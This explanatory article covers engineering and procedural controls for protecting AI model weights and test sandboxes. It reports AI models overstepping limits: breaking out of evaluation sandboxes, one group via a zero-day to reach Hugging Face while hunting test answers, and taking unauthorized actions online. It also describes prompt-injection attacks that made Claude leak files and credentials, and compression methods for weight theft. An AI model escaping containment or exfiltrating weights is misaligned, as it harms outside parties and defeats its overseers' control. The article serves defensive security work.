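# Engineering and procedural controls for securing AI model weights and evaluation environments

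## What is protected, and from whom

Developers of advanced AI models have two security problems that most software companies do not. They must stop anyone from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and they must stop the model from acting on outside computers while they test it for dangerous abilities. For both, they use engineering controls, which limit what can happen even if nobody acts correctly at the moment of danger, and procedural controls, which work only if people follow a rule, make a check or respond to a signal. The balance between the two became urgent in the summer of 2026, when two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

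### Model weights

A language model is a file of numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the count in the billions. The largest models take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organization RAND that supplied much of this subject's vocabulary.

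The weights file holds nearly everything that is expensive to produce in a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and in December 2026 ProtoThema's *No one is safe* put the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. A thief avoids that expense and, by RAND's reckoning, needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

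Weights are easier to guard than most other secrets an AI company might have stolen. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many employees need to know it. Much training data comes from the public web. Weights can take up terabytes, which is too much to memorize, and few tasks require unrestricted access to the whole file.

Stealing weights means copying them, which leaves the original in place. This is usually called exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of a protected system. Whoever holds the copy can make more, and the developer cannot switch any of them off, as it could with a model running on its own servers. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that was circulating online by March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive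 confirmed a leak in January 2024.

A stolen model also comes without most of its protections. Some safeguards run on the developer's servers, where the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. CBS News explains that Anthropic could ban users who had employed its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. Other safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who can edit the weights can remove those refusals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on models with public weights are "effectively meaningless", and a thief is in the same position as someone who downloads such a model. The second *International AI Safety Report*,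 by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that stolen weights from a closed model may have no safeguards in the first place, which would put the thief in an even better position.

### Evaluation environments

An evaluation environment is the computers, networks and tools that a developer or outside tester uses to test a model. Much of this testing checks for abilities that could do harm, and the results affect what companies release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

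When a model refuses to attack a computer, the tester doesn't learn whether it could. Refusals can fail, and someone who steals the model can remove them, so testers want to measure its underlying ability. They therefore often use versions with reduced safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public product. In a test of hacking ability, the tester gives such a version hacking tools and a target, and tells it to attack. Because the model is less likely to restrain itself, safety depends heavily on the controls around it.

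Those surroundings usually include a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the code that a model runs. Testers try to block or restrict outbound traffic, which is data leaving a protected system for any other network. They may use an allow-list, a rule that blocks everything except named programs, services or destinations. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI describing a setup that let models install software packages through an intermediary server and gave them no other network access. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out through that server by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

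A model does not always need that much skill to escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system less protected than its operators believe. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Testers who deliberately give a model internet access therefore need other controls to limit what it does.

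### Two different boundaries

Security controls must keep model weights from leaving the systems that store them and keep a tested model's actions inside the evaluation environment. A defense that suits one task can be useless for the other. For example, RAND expects the size of the weights to make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent, since terabytes take time to move. But a harmful action, such as sending one command to someone else's server or logging in with a stolen password, may involve so little data that an alarm for large transfers would miss it.

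A company sells access to its model over the internet, so the machines that hold the weights must accept requests from outsiders all day. An evaluation environment has no customers, so its operators could in principle disconnect it, but they would then have to give up tests that need fresh software or a live network. Theft of weights harms the developer first and then anyone the thief uses the model against, while an escape during a test can harm a company that had no part in the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such an escape in *Transformer* to a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

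The principle of least privilege applies to both model weights and evaluation environments. It means giving each person or program only the access that its job requires. An employee who never handles weights should have no way to access them, and a model that needs one software library should not have access to the whole internet.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

For its 2024 study RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. The authors listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories:

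- running unauthorized code
- compromising credentials such as passwords
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorized physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting job candidates

The attack methods range from mundane tricks to military takeover. They include exploiting a misconfiguration and stealing a forgotten second copy of the weights from a less secure machine. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods in the real world. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

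The study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each level should stop. From SL3 up, it also recommends multiple independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | None specified |
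| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind that the top states can run more than 100 times a year | 4 |
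| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | The handful of operations that those states put first | 8 |

An insider, in the SL3 row, is someone with legitimate access who misuses it.

To decide what each level needed, RAND asked its experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. The ratings assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. RAND then added defenses against a method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for state attackers, so a company could reasonably ignore them if it was guarding only against criminals rather than states.

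The same attack can have very different chances of success depending on the attacker. RAND's announcement of the study (2024) gives the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine learning software around a model. In a single operation, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of success, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. If an amateur's chance were as high as 20 percent and five amateurs tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

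These figures are estimates, which RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In practice, the levels are more useful as agreed names for attackers than as a measure of how safe a company is. RAND states more firmly that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, which matters for any comparison of controls. For example, excellent software security does not protect against a bribed employee.

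RAND has since developed the framework further. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies it to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models. Outside RAND, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts the term "SL5" for a detailed standard. But *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still listed specifying each level's concrete requirements as future work.

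On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with security assessments, that OpenAI and Anthropic rated at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report is still plausible, because *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the leading companies at roughly SL3, and Anthropic acknowledged gaps against sophisticated insiders and state hackers in its August 2026 risk report, as Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. A company at that level can expect to withstand most criminals, but not a determined intelligence agency.

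### The model as a possible adversary

RAND's five classes of attacker all consist of people, and an AI model working inside a company does not fit neatly into any of them. Like an employee, it already has legitimate access to code and tools, and it may also have the hacking skill of a capable outsider. The *threat model* of the SL5 Standard treats models that might sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves as "a distinct form of insider threat".

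Among the risks Transformer describes, a malicious employee could direct an otherwise well-behaved model to hand its weights to a foreign government. A model that got out of its sandbox could also, without being told to, copy its weights and research code to a server the company does not control. In that case, a failure to contain a test would also be a theft of weights, so securing the evaluation environment is part of protecting the weights.

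A model can breach security without malice. The models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. A model that pursues an assigned goal too hard may treat a security barrier as one more obstacle, and its motive makes little difference to the people who design the barrier. Some controls for human insiders, such as background checks and the threat of prosecution, have no obvious equivalent for a model, but limits on access and outbound traffic still apply.

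### The public record on weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with the leaks at Meta and Mistral if "theft" means breaking in to take a copy and "leak" means passing one on.

The finding appears to hold for the leading models a year later, though two events in 2026 came close to contradicting it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April a group of unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had provided to a contractor. This was a serious breach, but using the model did not give them a copy of its weights, and Anthropic could still cut them off. In October, attackers twice breached Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing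 info during October breaches*, lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among what they reached, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) mentions partially created AI models. If any of this included weights, the breach was probably a form of weight theft, though from a hosting company rather than the developer of a leading model.

The record is more reassuring about criminals than about states. A criminal who published or sold a stolen leading model would probably reveal the theft, but a state might use one secretly, and the developer, still holding its own copy, might not notice. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

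## What makes a control engineering or procedural

A control is engineering rather than procedural if it would still hold after everyone forgot the rule it enforces. Suppose a company bans internet access on its test machines. Using machines with no network hardware is an engineering control, because they stay offline even if the whole staff forgets the ban. If staff instead use a checklist to disconnect the machines before each test, the control is procedural, since the protection ends the first time someone skips the checklist.

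Forgetting here means any innocent lapse, including haste and misunderstanding. It does not cover someone who deliberately breaks the rule. Even if a control would withstand years of innocent lapses, an administrator may be able to switch it off in a minute, so it also helps to ask who can make an exception.

The word "today" matters because people have to maintain almost every engineering control. A sandbox that nobody updates will still confine code today, but after a year it may have flaws that any attacker can look up.

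### Three other distinctions

Engineering and procedural controls can each be used to prevent harm or to detect it. For example, software that automatically records every command a model runs is an engineering control, but it only helps detect harm. A guard who turns away visitors without badges is a procedural control that prevents entry.

Both physical and digital controls can be either engineering or procedural. The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for entrance vestibules that stop one person from slipping in behind another, which are physical engineering controls. It also calls for two-person integrity in the most sensitive areas, meaning that nobody is alone there. This physical control is procedural unless something like a double lock enforces it.

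The third confusion is between a written policy and a mechanism. A policy states what should happen, and either people or machines may carry it out. The rule "test machines may contact only the package server" depends on people when it is written in a staff handbook, but a firewall, which filters network traffic, can be configured to apply it to every connection.

### The hierarchy of controls in industrial safety

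The term "engineering control" comes from industrial safety, where it is one level in the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks five levels from most to least preferred. The workplace examples below are NIOSH's, and the AI counterparts are loose analogies.

| Level | In a workplace | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
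| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Delete a copy of the weights that nobody needs |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based inks with plant-based ones | Give a tested model a stored copy of a website instead of the live internet |
| Engineering controls | Barriers and ventilation | A sandbox, or a physical cap on outbound traffic |
| Administrative controls | Training and job rotation | Staff training and checklists |
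| Personal protective equipment | Gloves and respirators | The defenses of an outside company that an escaped model might attack |

The main division is between the top three levels, which NIOSH prefers because they work "without significant human interaction", and the bottom two, which need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Elimination and substitution, like engineering controls, therefore usually pass the forgetting test, and "engineering control" in the broad sense covers all three.

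According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls need little action from users and prevent users from modifying or interfering with them. Such controls are less likely to fail because someone forgets a step or makes an exception. NIOSH lists limiting access to dangerous machinery as an administrative control. That description fits a sign or a rule, but a locked cage around the same machine would be an engineering control with the same purpose.

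The analogy is imperfect because a thief or a capable model, unlike solvent fumes in a ventilated room, may search for gaps in the controls. The categories could be useful even if the ranking does not hold against an intelligent opponent.

### How NIST used to divide security controls

Computer security has had a similar division. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, maintains the catalog of controls on which Thiergart and colleagues built their standard. It used to sort security controls into three classes:

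- **Operational controls** are those that people, rather than systems, mainly carry out.
- **Technical controls** are those that the information system itself mainly carries out, through its hardware, software or firmware (the low-level software built into a device), according to NIST's *technical controls* entry.
- **Management controls** deal with managing risk and security, in NIST's definition.

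Operational controls correspond roughly to procedural ones, and technical controls to engineering ones. Physical barriers don't fit this match, because a concrete wall is neither a task people perform nor part of a computer's hardware. Under the forgetting test, the wall is an engineering control because it stays up even if people forget about it. Management controls, such as deciding how much risk to accept, have no direct counterpart because they determine which other controls a company installs but do not themselves stop an attack.

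NIST's catalog no longer uses the three classes. A 2015 government glossary that NIST reproduces explains that it was "not always clear" which class a control belonged to. The current edition, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), instead indicates who typically implements each control: "S" for a system, through technical means; "O" for an organization, through a person using nontechnical means; and "O/S" for either or both.

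NIST calls even these labels "notional", and some are surprising. Access enforcement gets an S but least privilege gets an O, probably because software can enforce a list of permissions, but a person has to work out what each job requires. An allow-list for software gets an O/S. The labels are most informative where related controls receive different ones, because the difference often shows which part of the work a machine can do and which part needs a person.

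### Degrees of enforcement

Engineering controls also differ in how hard they are to get around. In 2026, a developer who blogs as georgebuilds proposed the *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (AST), which scores the strength of enforcement from 0 to 4. The scale became more widely known through TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, in which the chief executive of the software company Coder applied it to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The table shows how the scale applies to a program's network access.

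| Score | Name | Meaning | Example for network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces the limit | The program can connect to anything |
| 1 | Cooperative | The confined program can ignore or bypass the limit | A setting asks programs to use a filtering server, but they can connect directly |
| 2 | Software-enforced | The program cannot bypass the limit from inside, but the operator can change it from outside | Software outside the program's control sends all its traffic through a filter |
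| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The core of the operating system (the kernel) enforces the limit, and even the operator cannot loosen it during the session | The kernel refuses connections to unapproved addresses |
| 4 | Structural | The protected resource, or the route to it, does not exist inside the sandbox | The sandbox has no network device |

The scale depends largely on who can make an exception. A score of 1 means the confined program can make one for itself, 2 means only the operator can, 3 means nobody can until the session ends, and 4 means there is nothing to make an exception to. If a sandbox has an escape hatch, meaning any built-in way around its restrictions, the taxonomy caps its score at 1 however good the rest of the design is.

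Two Anthropic products illustrate the difference. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code, its programming tool, has a privileged process outside the sandbox that determines for each command whether to enforce the restrictions. A persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without them. The first version of Claude Cowork, a tool for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and no component could grant an exception. The whole product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that directs Claude's work outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

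A sandbox gets a separate score for each of seven layers, including its files, network and credentials, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. Even in a very strong virtual machine, a program with open network access can send out every secret it can read. georgebuilds considers the most common setup to be a strong virtual machine with an open network and passwords the program can see, and calls it a "false sense of security".

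Software with a high score can still have flaws. TechRadar's author estimated that the network boundary in OpenAI's July test would have scored 2. The models found a zero-day, so they did not need an operator to loosen the boundary. Even some designs that score 4 run inside an ordinary program on the host computer, where a memory bug could expose the whole machine.

The scores are tentative because the first version of the taxonomy is still awaiting community review, and TechRadar notes that nearly all of its product ratings come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. Even so, the scale is more precise than the word "sandboxed", which can describe either a setting that a program can ignore or a machine with no network device.

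### Hard cases

A two-approval requirement enforced by software is an engineering control, because the software would refuse to proceed with one approval even if everyone forgot the rule. But the software cannot make the second person read the request. NIST's labels reflect this uncertainty. Dual authorization is labeled S when it governs access in general, but O/S when it protects audit records or changes to a system's configuration.

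Approval can become a habit. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 percent of its permission requests. These were single approvals in an everyday tool, and most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not show that 93 percent of dangerous requests would get through. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. Requiring a second approver adds little protection if both people approve by reflex.

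**A firewall rule that an administrator can edit.** A firewall is an engineering control whose settings depend on a procedure. It passes the forgetting test because it keeps blocking traffic without anyone's attention. But it fails if an administrator opens it and forgets to close it, or if the rule was wrong from the start. NIST labels the enforcement of information flow rules S and the process for approving configuration changes O.

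The sandbox taxonomy is inconsistent on this case. It defines a 3 as enforcement that even the operator cannot weaken during a session, but gives a 3 to iptables, a standard Linux packet filter whose rules an administrator can normally change at any time. By that definition, an ordinary editable firewall should score 2.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. It is about as strong as a control can be against a network attack, because there is nothing to connect to. But people still need to move data in and out, and if they use portable drives, the gap's protection depends on the rules about those drives. NIST labels a ban on portable storage O, meaning that people carry it out by nontechnical means, and if everyone forgot the ban, someone would soon plug in a drive.

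The SL5 Standard shows how far engineering can reduce this dependence. It puts the weights in an enclosed part of an air-gapped network, where a physical limit on bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave, should prevent theft even if other measures fail. The processors there run only code with an approved cryptographic signature. However, the standard requires any transfer too large for the bandwidth limit to travel on encrypted physical media. The limit doesn't apply to a drive that someone carries out, so the security of those transfers depends on the encryption, who holds the keys and who may carry the drive.

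**An automatic alarm that a person must answer** is partly an engineering control and partly a procedural one. The detector works without anyone remembering it, but the alarm stops nothing unless someone responds. NIST marks real-time alerts S (implemented by the system) and the review of audit records O (implemented by the organization). A company that counts the whole alarm as an engineering control overlooks the human response. The sandbox taxonomy has a similar gap. As TechRadar points out, it scores the quality of a system's logs but not how quickly an anomaly reaches a human, so a sandbox could score well and still leave an intrusion unnoticed for days. If the alarm cut the connection itself, the whole control would be engineered, but people would have to deal with false alarms that interrupted legitimate work.

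### Controls as chains

Most real controls have at least one engineered part and at least one human part, and the timing of the human part matters most. An administrator writes a firewall rule before an attack, when colleagues have time to check and test it. The person who answers an alarm has to act during the attack. It is therefore reasonable to call the firewall an engineering control and the alarm a procedural one, even though both contain software and depend on people. Two-person approval is harder to classify, because the software reliably requires two decisions but people make those decisions when the control is needed.

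Engineers can often design a control so that people set limits in advance instead of deciding case by case. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that confined changes to the user's workspace and denied network access by default, permission requests fell by 84 percent because the preset limits replaced most individual decisions.

A decision made in advance can still be wrong, and software will then enforce the mistake every time. Claude Cowork needed to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its allow-list included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic concluded that its designers should have treated each entry as permission to use everything that destination offers. The fix was a second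 filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials.

### Behavioral controls

Prompts and training are behavioral controls, a third kind alongside engineering and procedural ones. They work by changing what the model tends to do. A prompt telling a model that it has no internet access changes nothing in the network and requires nothing of the staff. If the network is in fact open, the prompt is false, and a model acting on it may treat a real server as a simulated one. Training a model to refuse certain requests also places no constraint on hardware or staff.

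Anthropic makes a similar distinction between the environment, which sets a hard boundary on what a model can reach, and prompts, training and classifiers (programs that judge whether an action looks harmful), which shape only what the model "tends to do". Classifiers are a borderline case because one that runs outside the model and blocks actions passes the forgetting test. Such a classifier is better described as an engineering control with a known error rate. Anthropic's automatic approval system for Claude Code, for example, catches about 83 percent of overeager actions before they happen.

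Behavioral and procedural controls both rely on someone or something following instructions, but a behavioral control relies on the model it is supposed to restrain. Models can also fail the forgetting test by literally losing their instructions. A practitioner quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents for software engineering, described a system that launched several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents ran out of working memory, lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The study recommends enforcing high-risk limits below the level of the prompt, for example by intercepting the model's commands.

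*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which a procedural control and an engineering control both prevented prohibited actions, but in different ways. With a prompt that set out rules of conduct, AI agents attempted no prohibited actions in 384 episodes. With an external guard that could stop a prohibited action before it took effect, they made attempts in 51 of 384 episodes, and the guard blocked them all.

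Neither approach had any violations, so the count alone gives no reason to prefer the guard. It is also not strong evidence for either approach, because if the episodes were independent and the true violation rate were 0.8 percent, all 384 would still be clean about one time in twenty (0.992³⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05). External guards are not always reliable either, since a different guard had a violation rate of 6.8 percent in a related test in the same study.

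The better argument for an external control is that engineers can inspect it. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proving mathematically that the software between a model and the outside world enforces a safety rule for every output the model could produce. Nobody can currently prove the same of a prompt. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the verified software, and it does not cover the content of what the model writes, such as whether a statement is true.

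*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that training cannot make a model's actions safe, because the model's input does not show what the user intends or has authority to do. In one example, a request hidden in a document told the model to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by deleting a real account. The original model refused, but a version with extra training against such attacks complied 78 percent of the time, because the request contained none of the words it had learned to associate with danger.

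That result shows only that one kind of training can backfire. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of attacks that plant malicious instructions, single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5 to 6 percent. This is low for an everyday product, but a determined attacker can keep trying.

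The argument about missing information is more persuasive. In February 2026, during a security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from its legitimate user, so Claude had little reason to recognize it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outbound traffic and file access would have stopped it.

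Commenting in SC Media on the July incident, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, also recommended that businesses limit an agent's authority through its tools, credentials and access controls, and not only through its prompt.

Behavioral controls are especially weak after someone steals the weights and during tests with reduced safeguards, the two situations that matter most here. They are more useful when a model works inside the company with its safeguards intact, where they can make the model less likely to try to copy its own weights.

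## Technical limits on copying model weights

An intruder who has broken into an AI company's network still has to find the weights, read them in usable form and get them out. Engineering controls can obstruct each step. The SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as a preliminary draft in March 2026, combines several such controls in a design for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. At that stage most of a model's value would come from work inside the company, so the design has no connection to the public. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, uses weaker versions of some of these controls.

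### Keeping few copies in known places

Every copy of the weights is another target for theft, so companies can start by limiting where copies can be stored. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists restricted storage locations among its measures. (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's own label, distinct from RAND's SL3.) By February 2026, Anthropic had technical controls that stopped anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. The cloud platform blocks these writes, so the control works even if an engineer doesn't know the rule.

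The SL5 Standard calls the enclosed part of the network that holds the weights a "Weight Enclave", and each enclave must fit inside a single facility. A company may have enclaves at several sites but must not connect them directly by network.

Limiting copies of the weights is much harder for a model sold to the public, because a machine that answers customers needs the weights in its memory and a popular model has to run on many machines. Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and its 2025 report required such partners to have equivalent security controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of the same name, says the problem is growing because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security is uneven.

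### Blocking outbound traffic by default

A server can often connect to any address on the internet, so an intruder who runs a program on a server that holds model weights can send them out. Blocking outbound traffic by default limits the server to connections that someone has specifically approved.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had set its computing clusters to work this way, as part of a company-wide effort that began in April. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, which makes it harder for an intruder on one machine to pose as another service and use its connections. Anthropic's systems also reject operations on sensitive resources that come from unapproved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen password or access token to perform them from a home computer.

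Even with default blocking, data can still leave through any approved destination, as the uploads from Claude Cowork showed. A company that sells access to a model can't block the largest exception, which is the answers it sends to customers.

The air gap in the SL5 design removes both the connection and these exceptions. Traffic between the company's own sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would protect a long-distance link from a state attacker, and list this among their main open questions.

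### Enclaves that run only approved code

An air gap does not stop an intruder who is already on the inner network, perhaps through a researcher's workstation, so the enclave adds a second boundary inside the first. Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong in the enclave, such as those that train the model, run it or study its internal workings. All other systems stay outside and send requests to those inside.

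Engineers test each program before it can run in the enclave, then sign it cryptographically, using a secret key to compute a signature that matches that exact program. The chip checks the signature before running anything, and the check fails if someone has altered even one character. An intruder outside the enclave could still ask the model questions, but couldn't run a program that reads out its weights.

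Writing and running code interactively is a normal way to do research, but nobody may do it inside an enclave, because the enclave is meant to keep out unsigned code. Experiments that AI models design and run take place in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 network, where code can run without full human review.

A signature shows only that someone approved the program, which may still be unsafe, alone or in combination with others. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which an attacker arranges permitted operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks data. They suggest that the chip's firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, or that engineers could fuse many small operations into one larger program and verify it as a whole. They don't yet know whether either remedy is practical for training and the other work that an enclave has to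 do.

Anthropic's closest published equivalent restricts employees' devices to pre-approved software. This protects the laptops through which an intruder might enter, but it doesn't control what runs on the machines that hold the weights.

### A hardware cap on outbound bandwidth

If an intruder gets past all of this, a cap on outbound bandwidth can still make the copying slow. The protection follows from a short formula:

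time = size × compression ÷ (cap × share)

Size is the uncompressed size of the weights, and compression is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses them. The cap is the highest rate at which data can leave. Share is the fraction of that rate the thief can use, since legitimate traffic takes up some of it.

With a transfer cap of 1 megabyte a second, copying an uncompressed 1-terabyte model (10¹² bytes) takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. With a cap of 10 kilobytes a second, it takes 10⁸ seconds, or a little over 3 years. If a thief compresses the file to a quarter of its size but can use only half the cap, the copy takes half as long, because 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5.

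| Cap | No compression, whole cap | Compressed to 1/4, half the cap | Compressed to 1/16, whole cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 6 days | 17 hours |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 10 weeks |

The last column matters because a thief can compress a model further than its owner would. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, so the compressed model has to work immediately, and good quality has been hard to keep beyond about fourfold compression. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tested this by replacing small groups of weights with the closest entries in a shared codebook, compressing the remaining error in the same way, and retraining the damaged model.

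One experiment compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a factor of about 14, which the paper rounds to 16. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. Repairing the compressed model took about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training. Random weights repaired the same way scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file had kept real knowledge.

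A larger model, with 7 billion weights, did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent when it was compressed about tenfold. But it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Other measurements suggest they may be easier to compress. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 70 billion weights by a factor of 160, the numerical error stayed low, but they did not test whether that copy still worked. Compression by a factor of 16 is therefore unproven for a leading model, though a cautious defender should plan for it. To make copying take 3 years again, the defender would have to cut the cap from 10 kilobytes a second to 625 bytes.

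Making weights harder to compress helps very little. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the cost of compressing it rose by 3 to 10 percent. They also tried transforming the weights at intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces copied on different days would not fit together. A thief can partly undo this with standard matrix algebra. In their experiment, recovering one layer was easy, but rebuilding the whole model was much harder.

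#### Why the cap works without detection

A cap on outbound data limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. An intruder who sends out 10 kilobytes a second for 30 days takes 26 gigabytes. That is 2.6 percent of a 1-terabyte model, or about 41 percent of the same model compressed to a sixteenth of its size. Part of a model is generally worth far less than the whole, and a copy that takes years may be obsolete before it is complete.

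The cap has to be in hardware, because an intruder who took over an administrator's account could raise a limit set in software. It also has to apply to the whole enclave rather than to each machine separately. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own cap, that theft would finish 10,000 times sooner than copying all the weights from one server.

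Anthropic's bandwidth controls are less strict. In 2025 the company called them preliminary and said its security systems could block suspicious traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use, so the protection still depended on detection. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time and thought it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks. Setting limits helped early on by forcing the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. In February 2026 it still described the controls as making theft "more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest goal than making it infeasible. It is hard to judge from outside how tight the controls are now. The August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on weights, including bandwidth limits, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which.

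#### What the cap assumes

A low cap is practical only if the weights are far larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it doesn't hold. The assumption looks reasonable for internal company use. Brown and colleagues put an average user's text at ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A cap of 10 kilobytes a second allows 864 megabytes a day, enough for nearly 29,000 such users.

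AI agents that do research around the clock could produce far more text than that. The SL5 Standard suggests processing their output inside the enclave first, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or sending out only combined results. The model could also send out just the plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to carry out. The standard leaves the cap to be set according to the size of the model and the attackers the company expects.

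The assumption fails when training is spread across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and a full set of updates can be about as large as the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that carrying these updates on encrypted drives, as their standard requires, may make training across distant sites infeasible. They suggest that sites could train separately and exchange drives once a day, but call this idea speculative.

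### Models with millions of users

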